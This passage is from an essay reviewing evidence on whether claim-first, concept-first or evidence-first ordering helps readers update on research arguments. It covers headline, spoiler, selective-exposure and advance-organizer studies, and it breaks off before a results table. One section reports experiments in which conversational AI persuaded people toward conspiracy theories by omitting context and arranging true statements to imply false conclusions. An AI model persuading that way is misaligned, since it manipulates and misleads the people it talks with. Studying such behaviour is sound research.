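# Does Stating the Conclusion First Help Readers Update on Research Arguments?

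## The question, and four ways to order an argument

Anyone who writes up a research argument has to decide when to state the conclusion. The writer can put it in the title, after introducing an idea readers need to follow it, or at the end, after the evidence. The choice may affect whether people read the piece, what they take away from it, and whether they change their opinion as much as the evidence warrants. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied parts of this problem, but few experiments directly compare an opening that states a conclusion with one that introduces a concept.

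A short exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, illustrates the disagreement. In November 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and on AI safety, published *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* there. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it, and are therefore unlikely to allow an AI system to be deployed until it is solved. Illegible problems are obscure or hard to understand, so leaders may allow deployment before they are solved. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing a catastrophe, because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

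A commenter, Raemon, thought the title undersold this. Raemon would have assumed from it that the post only pointed out that illegible problems exist, which was already known. Raemon proposed titles that state the takeaway, such as "Legible AI problems are not the bottleneck", and argued that readers tend to remember takeaways stated in titles and forget posts with titles like "Musings on X".

Wei Dai admitted that he often writes posts that present a new concept and its implications, and that he sometimes does not want to spoil the ending. He feared that people would "glance at the title and decide whether they already agree or disagree", or think they knew what he was going to say, and not read on. He asked whether anyone had references on the effect and how strong it is. Raemon answered that the advice was based mostly on intuition, and suggested looking at the titles in the "Best of LessWrong"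 collection.

That collection is weak evidence. LessWrong compiles it from members' votes on how well posts more than a year old have held up. It leaves out the posts that people forgot, so we can't use it to check whether their titles were different. Members also vote for posts because they are important and correct, not only because they are memorable.

Another commenter doubted that leaving the conclusion out of the title offers much protection. This person thought that readers inclined to mistake an argument for a cruder one will do so under either title, and that Wei Dai's reputation would make them less likely to do it to him. The discussion includes an example of such pattern-matching, which means treating a new argument as a familiar position and answering that position instead. One reader wrote that the post set off alarm bells because it resembled a known type of argument, in which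 a clear improvement supposedly makes other people behave worse. The standard reply to that type is "good things are good". The reader did not necessarily endorse the reply and was open about where it came from. So leaving the conclusion out of the title does not prevent pattern-matching, though one comment can't show how often it happens.

### The four orders

A claim-first text states its conclusion in the title or opening, before any support. A concept-first text opens with a named idea, distinction or question that the argument needs, and holds back the verdict. An evidence-first text gives the reasons or data and states the conclusion at the end. With an implicit conclusion, the writer never states it and leaves the reader to draw it. Here is one message to a housemate in all four forms:

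| Order | Message |
|---|---|
| Claim-first | "The old freezer in the garage is pushing up our electricity bill. On Monday night the meter rose by three units. On Tuesday night, with the freezer unplugged, it rose by one." |
| Concept-first | "Every house has a night load, the electricity it uses while everyone is asleep. Ours was three units on Monday. On Tuesday, with the old garage freezer unplugged, it was one. The freezer is pushing up our bill." |
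| Evidence-first | "On Monday night the meter rose by three units. On Tuesday night, with the old garage freezer unplugged, it rose by one. The freezer is pushing up our electricity bill." |
| Implicit conclusion | "I've been looking into our electricity bill. On Monday night the meter rose by three units. On Tuesday night, with the old garage freezer unplugged, it rose by one." |

The claim-first message reveals the verdict early, while the concept-first message supplies a framework early. An experiment that moves a conclusion from the start of a text to its end tests only the timing of the verdict, so it comes closer to comparing claim-first with evidence-first writing. The concept-first message also contains a definition that the others lack. A fair experiment would have to define the night load in every version, or it would confuse the effect of the order with the effect of an extra explanation.

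As an example, Wei Dai offered his own July 2009 post *The Nature of Offense*, which he later said he could easily have called "Offense is about Status". He starts the post with three explanations that other forum members had given for why certain comments offended people. He then lists more behavior that people find offensive, such as leaving out someone's honorary title or making a joke at their expense, and asks what the items have in common. Only after that does he give his answer, that a remark offends when it implies that someone's social status is low or ought to be, and fit the three earlier explanations under it. The alternative title would have given readers the answer before they had seen the question.

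Several readers in 2009 called the answer obvious in retrospect, which lends some support to his worry, because people can easily skip a title whose claim sounds obvious once stated. A bare claim also leaves out its qualifications. One participant in the discussion defended the theory as a practical guide but conceded that "offense is all about status" is probably too simple. Under the other title, every reader would have seen something close to that simplification first.

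But "The Nature of Offense" is a poor example of a concept title, because it names a subject without mentioning status, the idea the argument depends on. "Legible vs. Illegible" is more useful, since a reader can start sorting problems with those two words alone. Wei Dai described part of his contribution as giving the concept "a convenient handle". A concept handle is a short, memorable name that helps people recall an idea and refer to it. The commenter who doubted the value of quiet titles noted that the blogger Scott Alexander strongly recommends concept handles. A writer who wants to be remembered can therefore state the conclusion or name the concept well.

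Researchers who compare the two orders have to measure belief in the conclusion itself, even for readers whose version held it back, because readers can't assign a probability to a concept. A reader can say how probable it is that offense is about status, but not how probable "the nature of offense" is. A LessWrong member recalled a similar explanation for why the site does not let readers vote "agree" or "disagree" on posts, which was that posts often lack a clear central proposition.

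### Five things an order might change

Raemon's argument was mainly about memory. Wei Dai's was about whether people start reading, and about what they assume before they do. Both could be right, because a title might cost a post some readers and still stay with those who remain. At least five outcomes need separate measurement:

- Opening the text, which a website can count in clicks.
- Understanding it. Can the housemate explain why a reading taken at night is informative?
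- Judging it, for instance by rating how strongly two nights of readings support the conclusion.
- Changing belief, which is the difference between how probable the conclusion seemed before reading and how probable it seems afterwards.
- Remembering it a week or a year later.

Studies often measure one of these outcomes and draw lessons about another. Some measure two, as did the headline experiments described in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Keep your headlines simple, stupid*, which covered both clicking and remembering. Research on misinformation has the same problem. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* warns that an intervention may improve one outcome and leave another unchanged, or affect it in an unintended way. It gives the example of a program that makes Democrats and Republicans better at spotting misinformation from the other party,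 which could also lower each side's opinion of the other.

### How far a belief should move

Updating means changing one's degree of belief in proportion to the strength of the evidence. Bayes' rule says what the proportion is, and it is simplest in terms of odds, a form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* lists among the principal rules for weighing evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

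The prior odds are the odds a person gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1:4, a probability of 20%. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3:1. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3:4 after a positive result, a probability of about 43%.

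A doctor who reasons correctly here still thinks the patient is probably healthy. Similarly, a reader who still disagrees after reading a good argument may have updated by the right amount.

The same evidence can also move two people by different numbers of percentage points. If a second doctor starts at 4:1, or 80%, the same test result takes this doctor to 12:1, or about 92%. The first doctor moved 23 percentage points and the second 12, though both updated correctly. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends thinking in logarithms of odds, partly because a given piece of evidence adds the same amount on that scale wherever a person begins. One can also run the rule backwards to check whether a change of mind was justified. In an example from *Odds technical explanation*, someone goes from a probability of 1/3 to 4/5. Their odds rise eightfold, from 1:2 to 4:1, which is justified only if the evidence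 is eight times as probable when the hypothesis is true as when it is false.

### Why more agreement is a poor measure of success

Most persuasion experiments ask which version of a message produces more agreement. For a writer who wants readers to update, this can pick the wrong version. Imagine readers who start at 50% and see either a strong argument, with a likelihood ratio of 4:1, or a worthless one whose evidence is equally probable whether or not the conclusion holds. The figures for the two formats are invented:

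| | Belief after the strong argument | Belief after the worthless argument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Format A | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| Format B | 70% | 54% | 16 points |

Format A produces more agreement in both columns, so it would look better in an experiment that used only the strong argument. But its readers agree almost as much with the weak argument as with the strong one. A research writer should want strong arguments to move readers more than weak ones, and Format B does better at this.

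Misinformation researchers use a similar measure. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a systematic review, defines discernment as the difference between people's responses to real information and to misinformation. This difference helps show whether an intervention made people doubt false items only by making them doubt everything. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, looked for that side effect in three survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They found that common interventions such as fact-checking and media literacy tips reduced false beliefs but also increased skepticism.

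Studies usually report the size of such effects as d or r. The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, a d of 0.20 is small. The statistic r measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an r of 0.10 is small. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. For example, *Changing beliefs or changing behavior* cites an average correlation of r = 0.17 between belief and behavior, so beliefs account for about 3% of the variation in what people do.

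By that standard, people are good at telling true news from false when someone asks them to. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that they rated true news as more accurate than false news (d = 1.12). They also leaned towards doubt, and were somewhat better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones (d = 0.32). Readers of arguments may therefore fail to tell strong arguments from weak ones, or they may tell them apart but be too doubtful or too trusting of both. However, these participants rated news items, and none of the studies varied the order of an argument.

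Experiments with conversational AI show that a change of belief alone tells us little about the quality of that change. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI system given one of several sets of instructions. A version that supplied facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points on average (d = 0.57). The effect was credibly weaker than the standard treatment's only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. People seem to have been responding to reasons, as they should.

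Yet *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the same kind of conversation can push belief the other way. When the researchers instructed the AI to use only accurate information, it refused or failed to argue for the conspiracy more often. When it did comply, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect. It could stress suggestive facts, omit context, and arrange true statements so that they implied a false conclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) estimates that an AI system designed for maximum persuasion would shift political opinions by 15.9 percentage points, against 9.4 for the average condition in the study, and warns that such systems may give out substantial amounts of inaccurate information. Inaccuracy did not seem to make the AI more persuasive, since explicitly telling one model to fabricate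 information did not significantly increase its effect.

None of these experiments varied when the conclusion appeared, but they suggest that a direct test of claim-first against concept-first writing would need a strong and a weak argument for the same conclusion, each in both orders. Measuring the change in belief is difficult because a researcher who asks people beforehand how probable they find the conclusion reveals it to them, so the concept-first readers no longer start without it. The researcher could instead ask weeks earlier, among many unrelated questions, or compare readers with a separate group who answer the question without having read anything.

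## Whether a stated conclusion makes people read on

Participants in an experiment usually read whatever the researcher gives them. Outside experiments, people choose from a list of titles, so the title affects who sees the argument. Presenting the conclusion and evidence in an order that helps readers update achieves little if hardly anyone opens the piece, or if everyone who opens it already agrees.

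### The title as a filter

A blogger writing in 2025 recommended thinking of a title as a classifier, which should get people who would enjoy the piece to click and keep away those who would dislike it. The blogger assumed that people expect most things online to be bad, and click only when a title gives them a strong sign that the piece is for them. A technical word can therefore help even if it puts off nearly everyone. For example, few people know that a pozzolanic admixture is an additive for concrete, but those who do are the audience for a post about it.

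The blogger had mixed feelings about putting the message in the title. It tells people a lot about what they will get, but it also irritates them, because so much writing picks a conclusion and then ignores or distorts whatever conflicts with it, and such a title can make a piece look like another example. The blogger also expected these titles to attract "refutations" from people who had not read the piece. Wei Dai had a similar fear that readers would judge a post by its title.

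Titles that name a new concept suit people who have already heard the name and want to know what it means, but they give everyone else little reason to click. The blogger also warned against copying the titles famous people use, because their names attract readers whatever the title is. That is another reason not to learn about titles from well-known LessWrong posts.

This advice comes from one writer's experience and is meant for attracting readers who will like the piece. A writer who wants people to update has a different goal, because someone who dislikes the conclusion may have the most to learn from the argument. A title that filters out everyone likely to be annoyed would also lose that reader.

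### Headline experiments

Much of the evidence on what makes people click comes from Upworthy, an American website whose headlines many people called clickbait. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes 32,487 experiments the site ran. In each one, the site randomly showed visitors one of several combinations of headline and image for the same article and recorded how many people clicked. Researchers can isolate the effect of the wording by comparing headlines that appeared with the same image.

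Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, compared 24,333 pairs of headlines. Headlines tended to get more clicks if they were longer or contained "I" or "my", "she" or "his", or negative words such as "wrong" or "awful". Those with "we" or "our" did worse. If only one headline in a pair had a negative word, its odds of winning were about 20% higher. But these features explain little. Using all of them together, the researchers predicted the winner correctly in 54.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was higher for pairs with a larger gap in clicks, but it peaked at 58.3%. The eleven features did not include whether a headline states a conclusion.

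Publishers also choose between revealing and withholding when they write headlines. A summary headline describes what the article contains, while a curiosity headline leaves something out so that people will click to find it. Experiments comparing the two have had mixed results. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, list nine earlier results, of which three favored summary headlines, two favored curiosity headlines and four showed no clear difference.

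One study on their list, Scacco and Muddiman's *The curiosity effect* (2019), comes fairly close to comparing a stated conclusion with a withheld one. Visitors to nine local newspaper websites favored summary headlines. In a separate laboratory experiment, people felt that summary headlines gave them enough information, which led them to expect that the article would be clearer and that they would engage with it more. This effect was tiny, at 0.03 points on a five-point scale for headlines phrased as questions. A curiosity headline is also only half of a concept-first opening, because it withholds the conclusion without supplying an idea that helps the reader follow the argument.

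Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that the results conflicted because researchers had sorted headlines into two types, when the amount of information in a headline varies by degree. Psychologists have found that people tend to be most curious when they have partial knowledge. People who know nothing about a subject may not care about it, and those who already know the answer have no reason to look. In one set of experiments, people most wanted to know the answer to a trivia question when they were about 50% confident in their own answer.

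To test this on headlines, the two researchers used a list of about 40,000 English words and phrases that people had rated for concreteness, on which "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62. They gave the names of people, places and organizations the top score, and averaged the scores in each headline. These averages correlated moderately with people's ratings of whole headlines (r = 0.61). The researchers then analyzed 8,977 Upworthy tests.

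More concrete headlines got more clicks when the headlines in a test were vague on average, and fewer when they were already concrete. The first pattern held in 8.7% of tests and the second in 50.9%. In the rest, concreteness made no reliable difference. The effects were small even at the extremes. Among the vaguest headlines, the predicted click rate was 0.91% for a fairly concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. Among the most concrete, it was 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the less concrete one. These differences correspond to d values of roughly 0.03 and 0.05, far below even a small effect.

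Concreteness is a different property from stating a conclusion, so this doesn't show that a title should hint at its conclusion without stating it. For example, "Offense is about status" states a conclusion in abstract words, while "The old freezer in our garage" is concrete but states no conclusion. Upworthy's visitors may also have had an unusual taste for vague headlines, as Aubin Le Quéré and Matias acknowledge.

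A concept title can also fail because people don't understand it. In one experiment in *Reading dies in complexity* (2024), 524 people looked at ten headlines and indicated which they would be likely to select. They were more likely to pick simple versions of *Washington Post* headlines than complex versions (odds ratio 2.83). Yet Gligorić and colleagues found no reliable link between clicks and a standard score for reading ease, so whether difficult wording deters readers may depend on the audience or on how researchers measure it.

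All of these studies measured only which headline people chose. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether people read on. In two experiments, participants took a short test on each chapter of an article and then decided whether to read the chapter or skip it. Those who were shown, before deciding, that they had answered only a third of the questions correctly were more likely to read the chapter than those who weren't shown how they had done.

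This gives some support to concept-first openings that pose a question the reader can't yet answer. It also fits Wei Dai's concern, because people who think they already know the argument will see no gap in their knowledge. But a writer can't show each reader a personal test score. A stated claim can also expose a gap, because readers who find it surprising may want to know how anyone could defend it.

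### Spoiling the ending

Wei Dai also said that he sometimes did not want to spoil the ending. Leavitt and Christenfeld (2011), in *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories*, tested the effect of spoilers on 819 students, using 12 short stories by writers such as Agatha Christie and Anton Chekhov. For each story they wrote a paragraph that gave away the outcome. Every student read one story after its spoiler, one without a spoiler, and one in which the spoiler served as the story's own first paragraph. They rated their enjoyment from 1 to 10:

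| Type of story | Unspoiled | Spoiled beforehand | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironic twist | 5.79 | 6.20 | 0.18 |
| Mystery | 6.60 | 7.29 | 0.34 |
| Literary | 5.03 | 5.50 | 0.22 |

Students enjoyed all three types of story more when they knew the outcome in advance. But they liked versions that revealed the ending in the first paragraph, the closest match to a claim-first text, only about as much as the originals. Leavitt and Christenfeld suggest that when a story opens by revealing an outcome, readers expect a further revelation at the end.

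Later experiments have not settled the matter. Two independent research groups, using different stories, found that spoilers reduced enjoyment. One group used short, blunt spoilers and the other used longer ones, so spoiler length alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. *The effects of spoiler types on audience immersion* (2026), which used viewers' heart rates to study immersion, found that video spoilers generally increased both comprehension and immersion. It also cautions that the effects can vary a good deal between viewers.

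Fiction would be a weak guide to how people read research even if these results agreed. The students had signed up to read the stories, so their ratings measure how much they enjoyed them, not whether they would have started or finished them. Someone who learns a paper's conclusion from its title may stop there because they have what they wanted. Unlike readers of detective stories, readers of research also have to decide whether the conclusion is true, and they may avoid a paper because they disagree with it.

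News stories are a little closer to research, and the evidence on them is just as mixed. *Thrilling News Revisited* (2016) altered news stories to make a good ending seem more or less likely. People who felt more suspense appreciated the stories more. But the alterations did not reliably change how much suspense people felt, so a writer can't count on creating suspense by withholding a conclusion. The alterations did change appreciation, though in a different pattern from the researchers' previous study.

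### Who clicks when the title takes a side

The click experiments count readers but don't measure their prior beliefs. A claim title might attract as many people as a concept title but a different mix of beliefs. Research on selective exposure, the tendency to choose material that supports one's existing views, is directly relevant.

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants in total. In a typical study, people state an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of titles or abstracts, half of which support their view. In an early example from 1961, mothers who believed that either heredity or environment mainly shapes a child could choose a speech arguing for either side, and most chose the one they agreed with.

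Across all the studies, people clearly preferred agreeable material (d = 0.36, an odds ratio of 1.92). At odds of 1.92 to 1, if 100 people each had to choose between an article on their side and one against it, about 66 would choose the agreeable one, but about 34 would still choose the opposing one.

The preference was stronger for issues tied to people's values (0.51) than for other issues (0.24), and it was 0.46 for politics. It was also stronger in people who were unsure of their views than in people who were confident (0.45 against 0.23), which suggests they were protecting themselves from a challenge they doubted they could answer. Better arguments may not reduce the preference. In studies that varied the apparent quality of the opposing material, it was stronger when the material came from an expert (0.38) than when it came from a weak source (0.13). That comparison rests on only eight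 groups of participants on each side and was statistically significant under just one of the two models that Hart and colleagues used.

The preference reversed when the opposing material was more useful for something people had to do. For instance, people who expected to debate an issue often wanted to know the other side's arguments. The average in such cases was −0.39, a preference for disagreement about as strong as the usual preference for agreement, though it comes from only 11 groups. Personal stakes alone did not reverse the preference, which was about the same whether the issue could affect participants personally (0.39) or not (0.35). So a writer may get further by showing skeptics how they could use an opposing argument than by telling them how much the subject matters.

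Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) propose in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* that people want answers to specific questions that have caught their attention, but also prefer to think about good news and ignore bad news. On this account, a title that states an unwelcome conclusion can lose readers both because it answers their question and because the answer is unpleasant.

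People can't avoid a disagreeable conclusion they can't see, so a concept title should attract a more mixed set of readers. This is an inference, because people in the selective-exposure studies chose between two visible positions rather than between a visible one and a hidden one. The studies are also old (median publication year 1981), and most participants were university students. A specialist who recognizes the author or the concept may guess the conclusion anyway.

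### People who never open the piece

Some people pass an argument on without reading it. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020 and found that people had shared about 75% of the links without clicking on them first. They did this more often with politically extreme content and with content that matched their own politics. Sundar, who had assumed that people read and think about what they share, called the result "a big surprise" in Penn State's announcement.

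The data cover only Facebook, and some of these people may have read the article elsewhere. Still, Sundar and colleagues conclude that superficial processing of headlines and preview text, rather than careful reading, drives the spread of political content. The study did not compare titles that state a conclusion with titles that withhold one. It also measured sharing, not commenting, so we can't use it to estimate how many online refutations come from people who never read the piece. But it does show that a writer should expect the title to spread without the argument. People who see only the title get an unsupported conclusion if it states a claim, and if it just names a concept, they may not learn what the author thinks about it.

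A small calculation shows how the number of readers, their prior views and the reactions of non-readers can combine. Suppose 1,000 people see a title, and each gives the conclusion a probability of 20%. The argument has a likelihood ratio of 4:1, so someone who read it and updated correctly would end at 50%. These people will soon have to debate the subject, which is the kind of situation in which Hart and colleagues found a preference for opposing material. More of them therefore open the piece when its title announces a claim they reject. But they read it looking for faults, so each of them moves less. All the figures are invented:

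| | Opponents who read it | Average change per reader | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim title | 100 | 6 points, to 26% | 600 points |
| Concept title | 30 | 15 points, to 35% | 450 points |

The claim title produces a third more updating in total, although each of its readers moves less than half as far as a reader of the concept title. All of the extra updating is warranted, because both groups still end well short of 50%. A researcher who assigned everyone to read the piece would measure only the change per reader, and would recommend the concept title.

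The result could easily reverse once we include the 900 people who saw the claim title but didn't read on. If the title annoyed them enough to lower their belief by an average of 0.2 points, the total would fall by 180 points to 420, below the concept title's 450. The 970 people who skipped the concept title saw no conclusion to react against. The claim title might instead raise belief among people who saw only the title, which would add to the total even though they saw none of the evidence. Click counts would miss either effect because they don't measure what people believe after scrolling past.

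## How headlines and opening claims shape understanding and memory

A piece's title and first lines affect how people read the rest. Psychologists have two main explanations for why an opening might help, and the explanations favor different orders. One is that readers look for a claim and attach the reasons to it, so they do better if the claim comes first. The other is that readers need to know what a text is about before its details make sense, and an opening can name the subject or a concept without giving away the conclusion.

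### Claims before reasons

In three experiments reported in *Constructing representations of arguments*, Britt and Larson (2003) had people read arguments of just two clauses, a claim and a reason. A claim-first argument would be "We should unplug the old freezer because it is pushing up our bill," and the reason-first version would be "The old freezer is pushing up our bill, so we should unplug it." People read claim-first arguments faster and later recalled them more accurately. The difference in speed did not depend on whether the reason began with a word like "because".

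Britt and Larson's explanation is that readers have a claim-centered argument schema, a mental template for arguments built around the claim. When the claim comes first, readers can attach the reason to it immediately instead of having to remember the reason without knowing what it supports. Britt and Larson also found that readers recognize claims partly by qualifiers and modal verbs such as "should". Readers read arguments with modal verbs faster, and recalled them better, when the claim came first.

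These experiments directly compare claim-first with evidence-first order, but the evidence-first readers had to wait only one clause for the conclusion. Readers of an essay might wait several pages, though they would usually have a title and some idea of the subject to help them. The arguments also required no new concepts, so the experiments don't show whether it hurts to explain one before stating the conclusion.

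People recalled the claims better than the reasons. That fits Raemon's view that readers remember takeaways, but it also means some readers will remember an author's conclusion without the reasons for it.

Readers may not even remember exactly what the claim was. In three further experiments, people read two-clause arguments, such as one for the view that the United States is right to intervene in other countries' affairs, then evaluated each argument and tried to recall it. They remembered the theme (American intervention) more accurately than the main predicate ("should intervene" or "is right to intervene"). They had less trouble with the predicates of short narrative statements, so the problem seems specific to arguments. Skilled readers had it too, though their recall was better overall. People who recalled predicates well were also better at detecting badly formed arguments, even after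 the researchers accounted for reading skill, but predicate recall explained only about 7% of the variation in detection.

Readers may misremember a conclusion even when the title states it, and in research, small changes to a claim matter. A reader who remembers the topic of Wei Dai's post but not its exact claim might later report that he called legible problems unimportant. His claim was about the value of further work on them, and the distorted version is much easier to attack.

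An early claim might be more useful in longer arguments that discuss objections. Wolfe (2013) notes that one-sided texts sometimes present counterarguments in order to refute them, and that students seem to struggle to understand both sides of such texts. Readers who know the author's position from the start should find it easier to tell which points the author accepts. Britt and Larson's two-clause arguments were too short to test this.

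### Passages that need a title

The best-known evidence for introducing the subject first comes from an experiment published in 1972 by the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson. They wrote a passage about an everyday task without naming it. One line, which Psychology Rocks' *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* reproduces, is "After the procedure is completed one arranges the materials into different groups again." Every word is familiar, but it is hard to picture what is going on.

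According to InThinking, a revision site for students, the researchers played a recording of the passage to 52 people. One group never learned the topic, another learned it only after listening, and a third read beforehand that the passage would be about washing clothes. Everyone then rated how well they had understood it, from 1 to 7, and wrote down what they could remember.

People who knew the topic beforehand gave an average rating of about 4.5, compared with a little over 2 in the other groups, and recalled roughly twice as many ideas. Learning the topic afterwards did not help, so knowing it beforehand must have helped people understand the passage as they heard it, not just recall it later.

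An opening can give readers a framework without stating a conclusion, as the topic "washing clothes" did. But Bransford and Johnson deliberately made their passage almost impossible to follow without its topic, and few research arguments are that obscure. The passage also described a procedure rather than arguing for anything.

The topic helped because the listeners already knew how to do laundry. The word "legible" can't help most people in the same way until they learn what Wei Dai means by it. The educational psychologist David Ausubel proposed the advance organizer for cases like this. It is introductory material, more general than what follows, that gives learners a framework for the later details. Ausubel thought it worked best when it used language and analogies the learner already knew.

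In *Ausubel*, a set of notes on Ausubel's 1960 experiment, Matuschak puts the benefit of the organizer at roughly half a standard deviation on a test. The comparison group also read some relevant background before the main passage, so the organizer group's advantage can't be due simply to extra reading.

Mahar (1992), in *Thirty years after Ausubel*, combined three decades of such studies and found that groups with an organizer outperformed 67% of the students without one. If the scores follow a bell curve, d is about 0.44. Many of the organizers were poor examples of the idea. In studies since 1980, 56% of them lacked the two features that Mahar found most important, both of which link unfamiliar material to something familiar. By the standard of Ausubel's theory and examples, 83% were generally incomplete. Good organizers might do better than the average, but researchers used the term for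 such different things that the average is a poor predictor of any particular introduction's effect.

In a later experiment, reported in *Effects of Advance Organizers on Learning for Differentiated Learners*, Chen and Hirumi studied 112 students taking an online course in health-related ethics. Before a textbook reading, one group looked at a concept map, another looked at a text outline, and a third went straight to the book. All the students took a quiz and answered questions about a scenario soon afterwards, then took similar tests four weeks later. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

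Among students who had scored well on the first quiz, those without an organizer averaged 67 out of 90 on the later one, compared with 62 for those given the concept map and 61 for those given the outline. Among the low scorers, those with an organizer did slightly better on both quizzes. Chen and Hirumi suggest that organizers may help weaker students and hinder stronger ones. But they sorted the students by a quiz taken after the reading, when the organizers could already have affected their scores. The subgroups were also small, and students could have looked up answers during the quizzes.

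If organizers did hinder people who already know a subject, that would matter to research writers. A newcomer might need a careful definition of "legible" that would bore a specialist. The earlier research that Chen and Hirumi review is divided on whether organizers help able students. In one study, an organizer seemed to interfere with learning among students who considered themselves able, but two meta-analyses from the early 1980s found that organizers helped at every ability level.

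A framework can also be useful at the end of a text. In another meta-analysis, graphic organizers (diagrams of how ideas relate) had a small positive effect on comprehension when used at the start of an activity, and a somewhat larger one when used as a summary at the end. The researchers cautiously attributed the difference to greater student involvement, since students more often made the closing diagrams themselves. This doesn't contradict Bransford and Johnson, because these students could presumably already follow their texts.

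### Holding back the verdict doesn't make an opening neutral

Knowing a text's topic can influence what people take from it, even if they haven't been told the conclusion. In a related experiment, Bransford and another colleague gave people an ambiguous passage with one of two themes, a peace march or a spaceship landing. People tended to recall the statements that fit their theme. Similarly, a housemate who has just learned what a "night load" is will think about appliances that run at night, and may not ask whether the price of electricity has gone up.

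Readers who aren't given a theme supply their own. In another study, physical education students and music students read two ambiguous passages. The physical education students thought the first was about wrestling and the second about playing cards, while the music students chose the other interpretation each time. Pattern-matching, like that of the LessWrong reader whose alarm bells went off, may work similarly. Either a clear claim or a well-explained concept might prevent this by giving readers a better framework first, but these studies didn't compare the two.

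Opening with a question also has a drawback. In a meta-analysis of 23 research reports, people who got learning objectives, directions or questions before reading a text learned more of the material relevant to these goals and less of everything else. Overall, they learned slightly more. Other research has linked the gain on relevant material to the extra time people spend on it. In a research article, an opening claim may narrow attention in the same way, and readers could then focus less on a limitation that the opening doesn't mention.

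### When the headline emphasizes the wrong thing

An opening claim can also mislead people who read the whole article. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested headlines that stressed a secondary point without being blatantly false. In the first experiment, 51 students at the University of Western Australia read two factual articles and two opinion pieces. The researchers varied only the headlines.

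The journalist Maria Konnikova described the materials in a *New Yorker* article, reprinted by 5election as *How Headlines Change the Way We Think* (2015). One factual article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in the past year but fallen by 10% over the decade, and explained that the long-term fall was what mattered. Its headline was either "Downward trend in burglary rate" or "Number of burglaries going up". One opinion piece contrasted a member of the public's worries about genetically modified (GM) food with a scientist's views. Its headline was either "GM foods are safe" or "GM foods may pose long-term health risks".

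After reading all four pieces, the students took a surprise quiz that tested both what they remembered and what they inferred. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* gives the average scores for the factual articles:

| | Effect of a misleading headline on memory | Effect on inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Factual articles | Worse, at 46% correct against 58% with a matching headline | None, and students expected crime to fall whichever headline they saw |
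| Opinion pieces | None | Students predicted much higher public-health costs from GM food |

Researchers using only a memory test might have concluded that the burglary headline misled people about crime, when readers still drew the right conclusion. They would also have missed the effect of the GM headline. That effect is more worrying for anyone who wants readers to update correctly, because everyone had read the same arguments about GM food and the headline gave them almost no reason to make different predictions. Some readers may have taken the headline as a sign of the editor's opinion, but that would justify only a small difference.

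Konnikova argues that students saw that the burglary headline didn't match the article and corrected for it, while the mismatch in the opinion piece was less obvious. Research arguments may often be more like the opinion piece, because readers have to weigh several considerations rather than check the title against one number. If so, readers may be slow to notice that a title overstates the paper's case.

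In the second experiment, 47 students read crime reports with a photograph of someone involved, such as the victim or the culprit. When the headline was about the criminal but the photograph showed the victim, students rated the victim more negatively, even though the caption and text both made clear who was pictured. Ecker and colleagues argue that headlines push readers toward one interpretation, and that readers then struggle to update their memory when the article corrects it. If so, a qualification late in a paper may not correct the impression left by an overconfident title.

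The experiment on articles had no neutral headline, such as "New burglary figures", so the 12-point gap in memory could mean that the matching headline helped, that the misleading one hurt, or both. The experiment is a good reason to avoid inaccurate claim titles, but it didn't compare accurate claim titles with concept titles, because every headline made a claim.

The effect on memory may also be unreliable. In 2021 a master's student repeated the basic design with 138 college students and articles about solitary confinement, stem cell research and wildfires. Misleading headlines made no difference to memory and skewed inferences only for the stem cell article. The student concluded that a misleading headline does not affect people who read the article sufficiently, but the stem cell result seems to count against that.

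### Stated findings and opening questions

Another pair of experiments comes closer to comparing claim-first with concept-first writing, because some headlines stated the finding and others asked a question. In *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, Carcioppolo, Lun and colleagues randomly gave American adults an accurate, exaggerated or question headline. Some people saw only the headline, while others also read the article. Participants answered three multiple-choice or true-or-false questions on what the article reported and three on applying it to a new situation.

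The first experiment, with 629 people, used an article about white wine and skin cancer. The second had 1,674 people and three articles, on air pollution, bitter tastes and HIV. The table gives an example of each type of headline from the second experiment, along with the results for people who read the full article:

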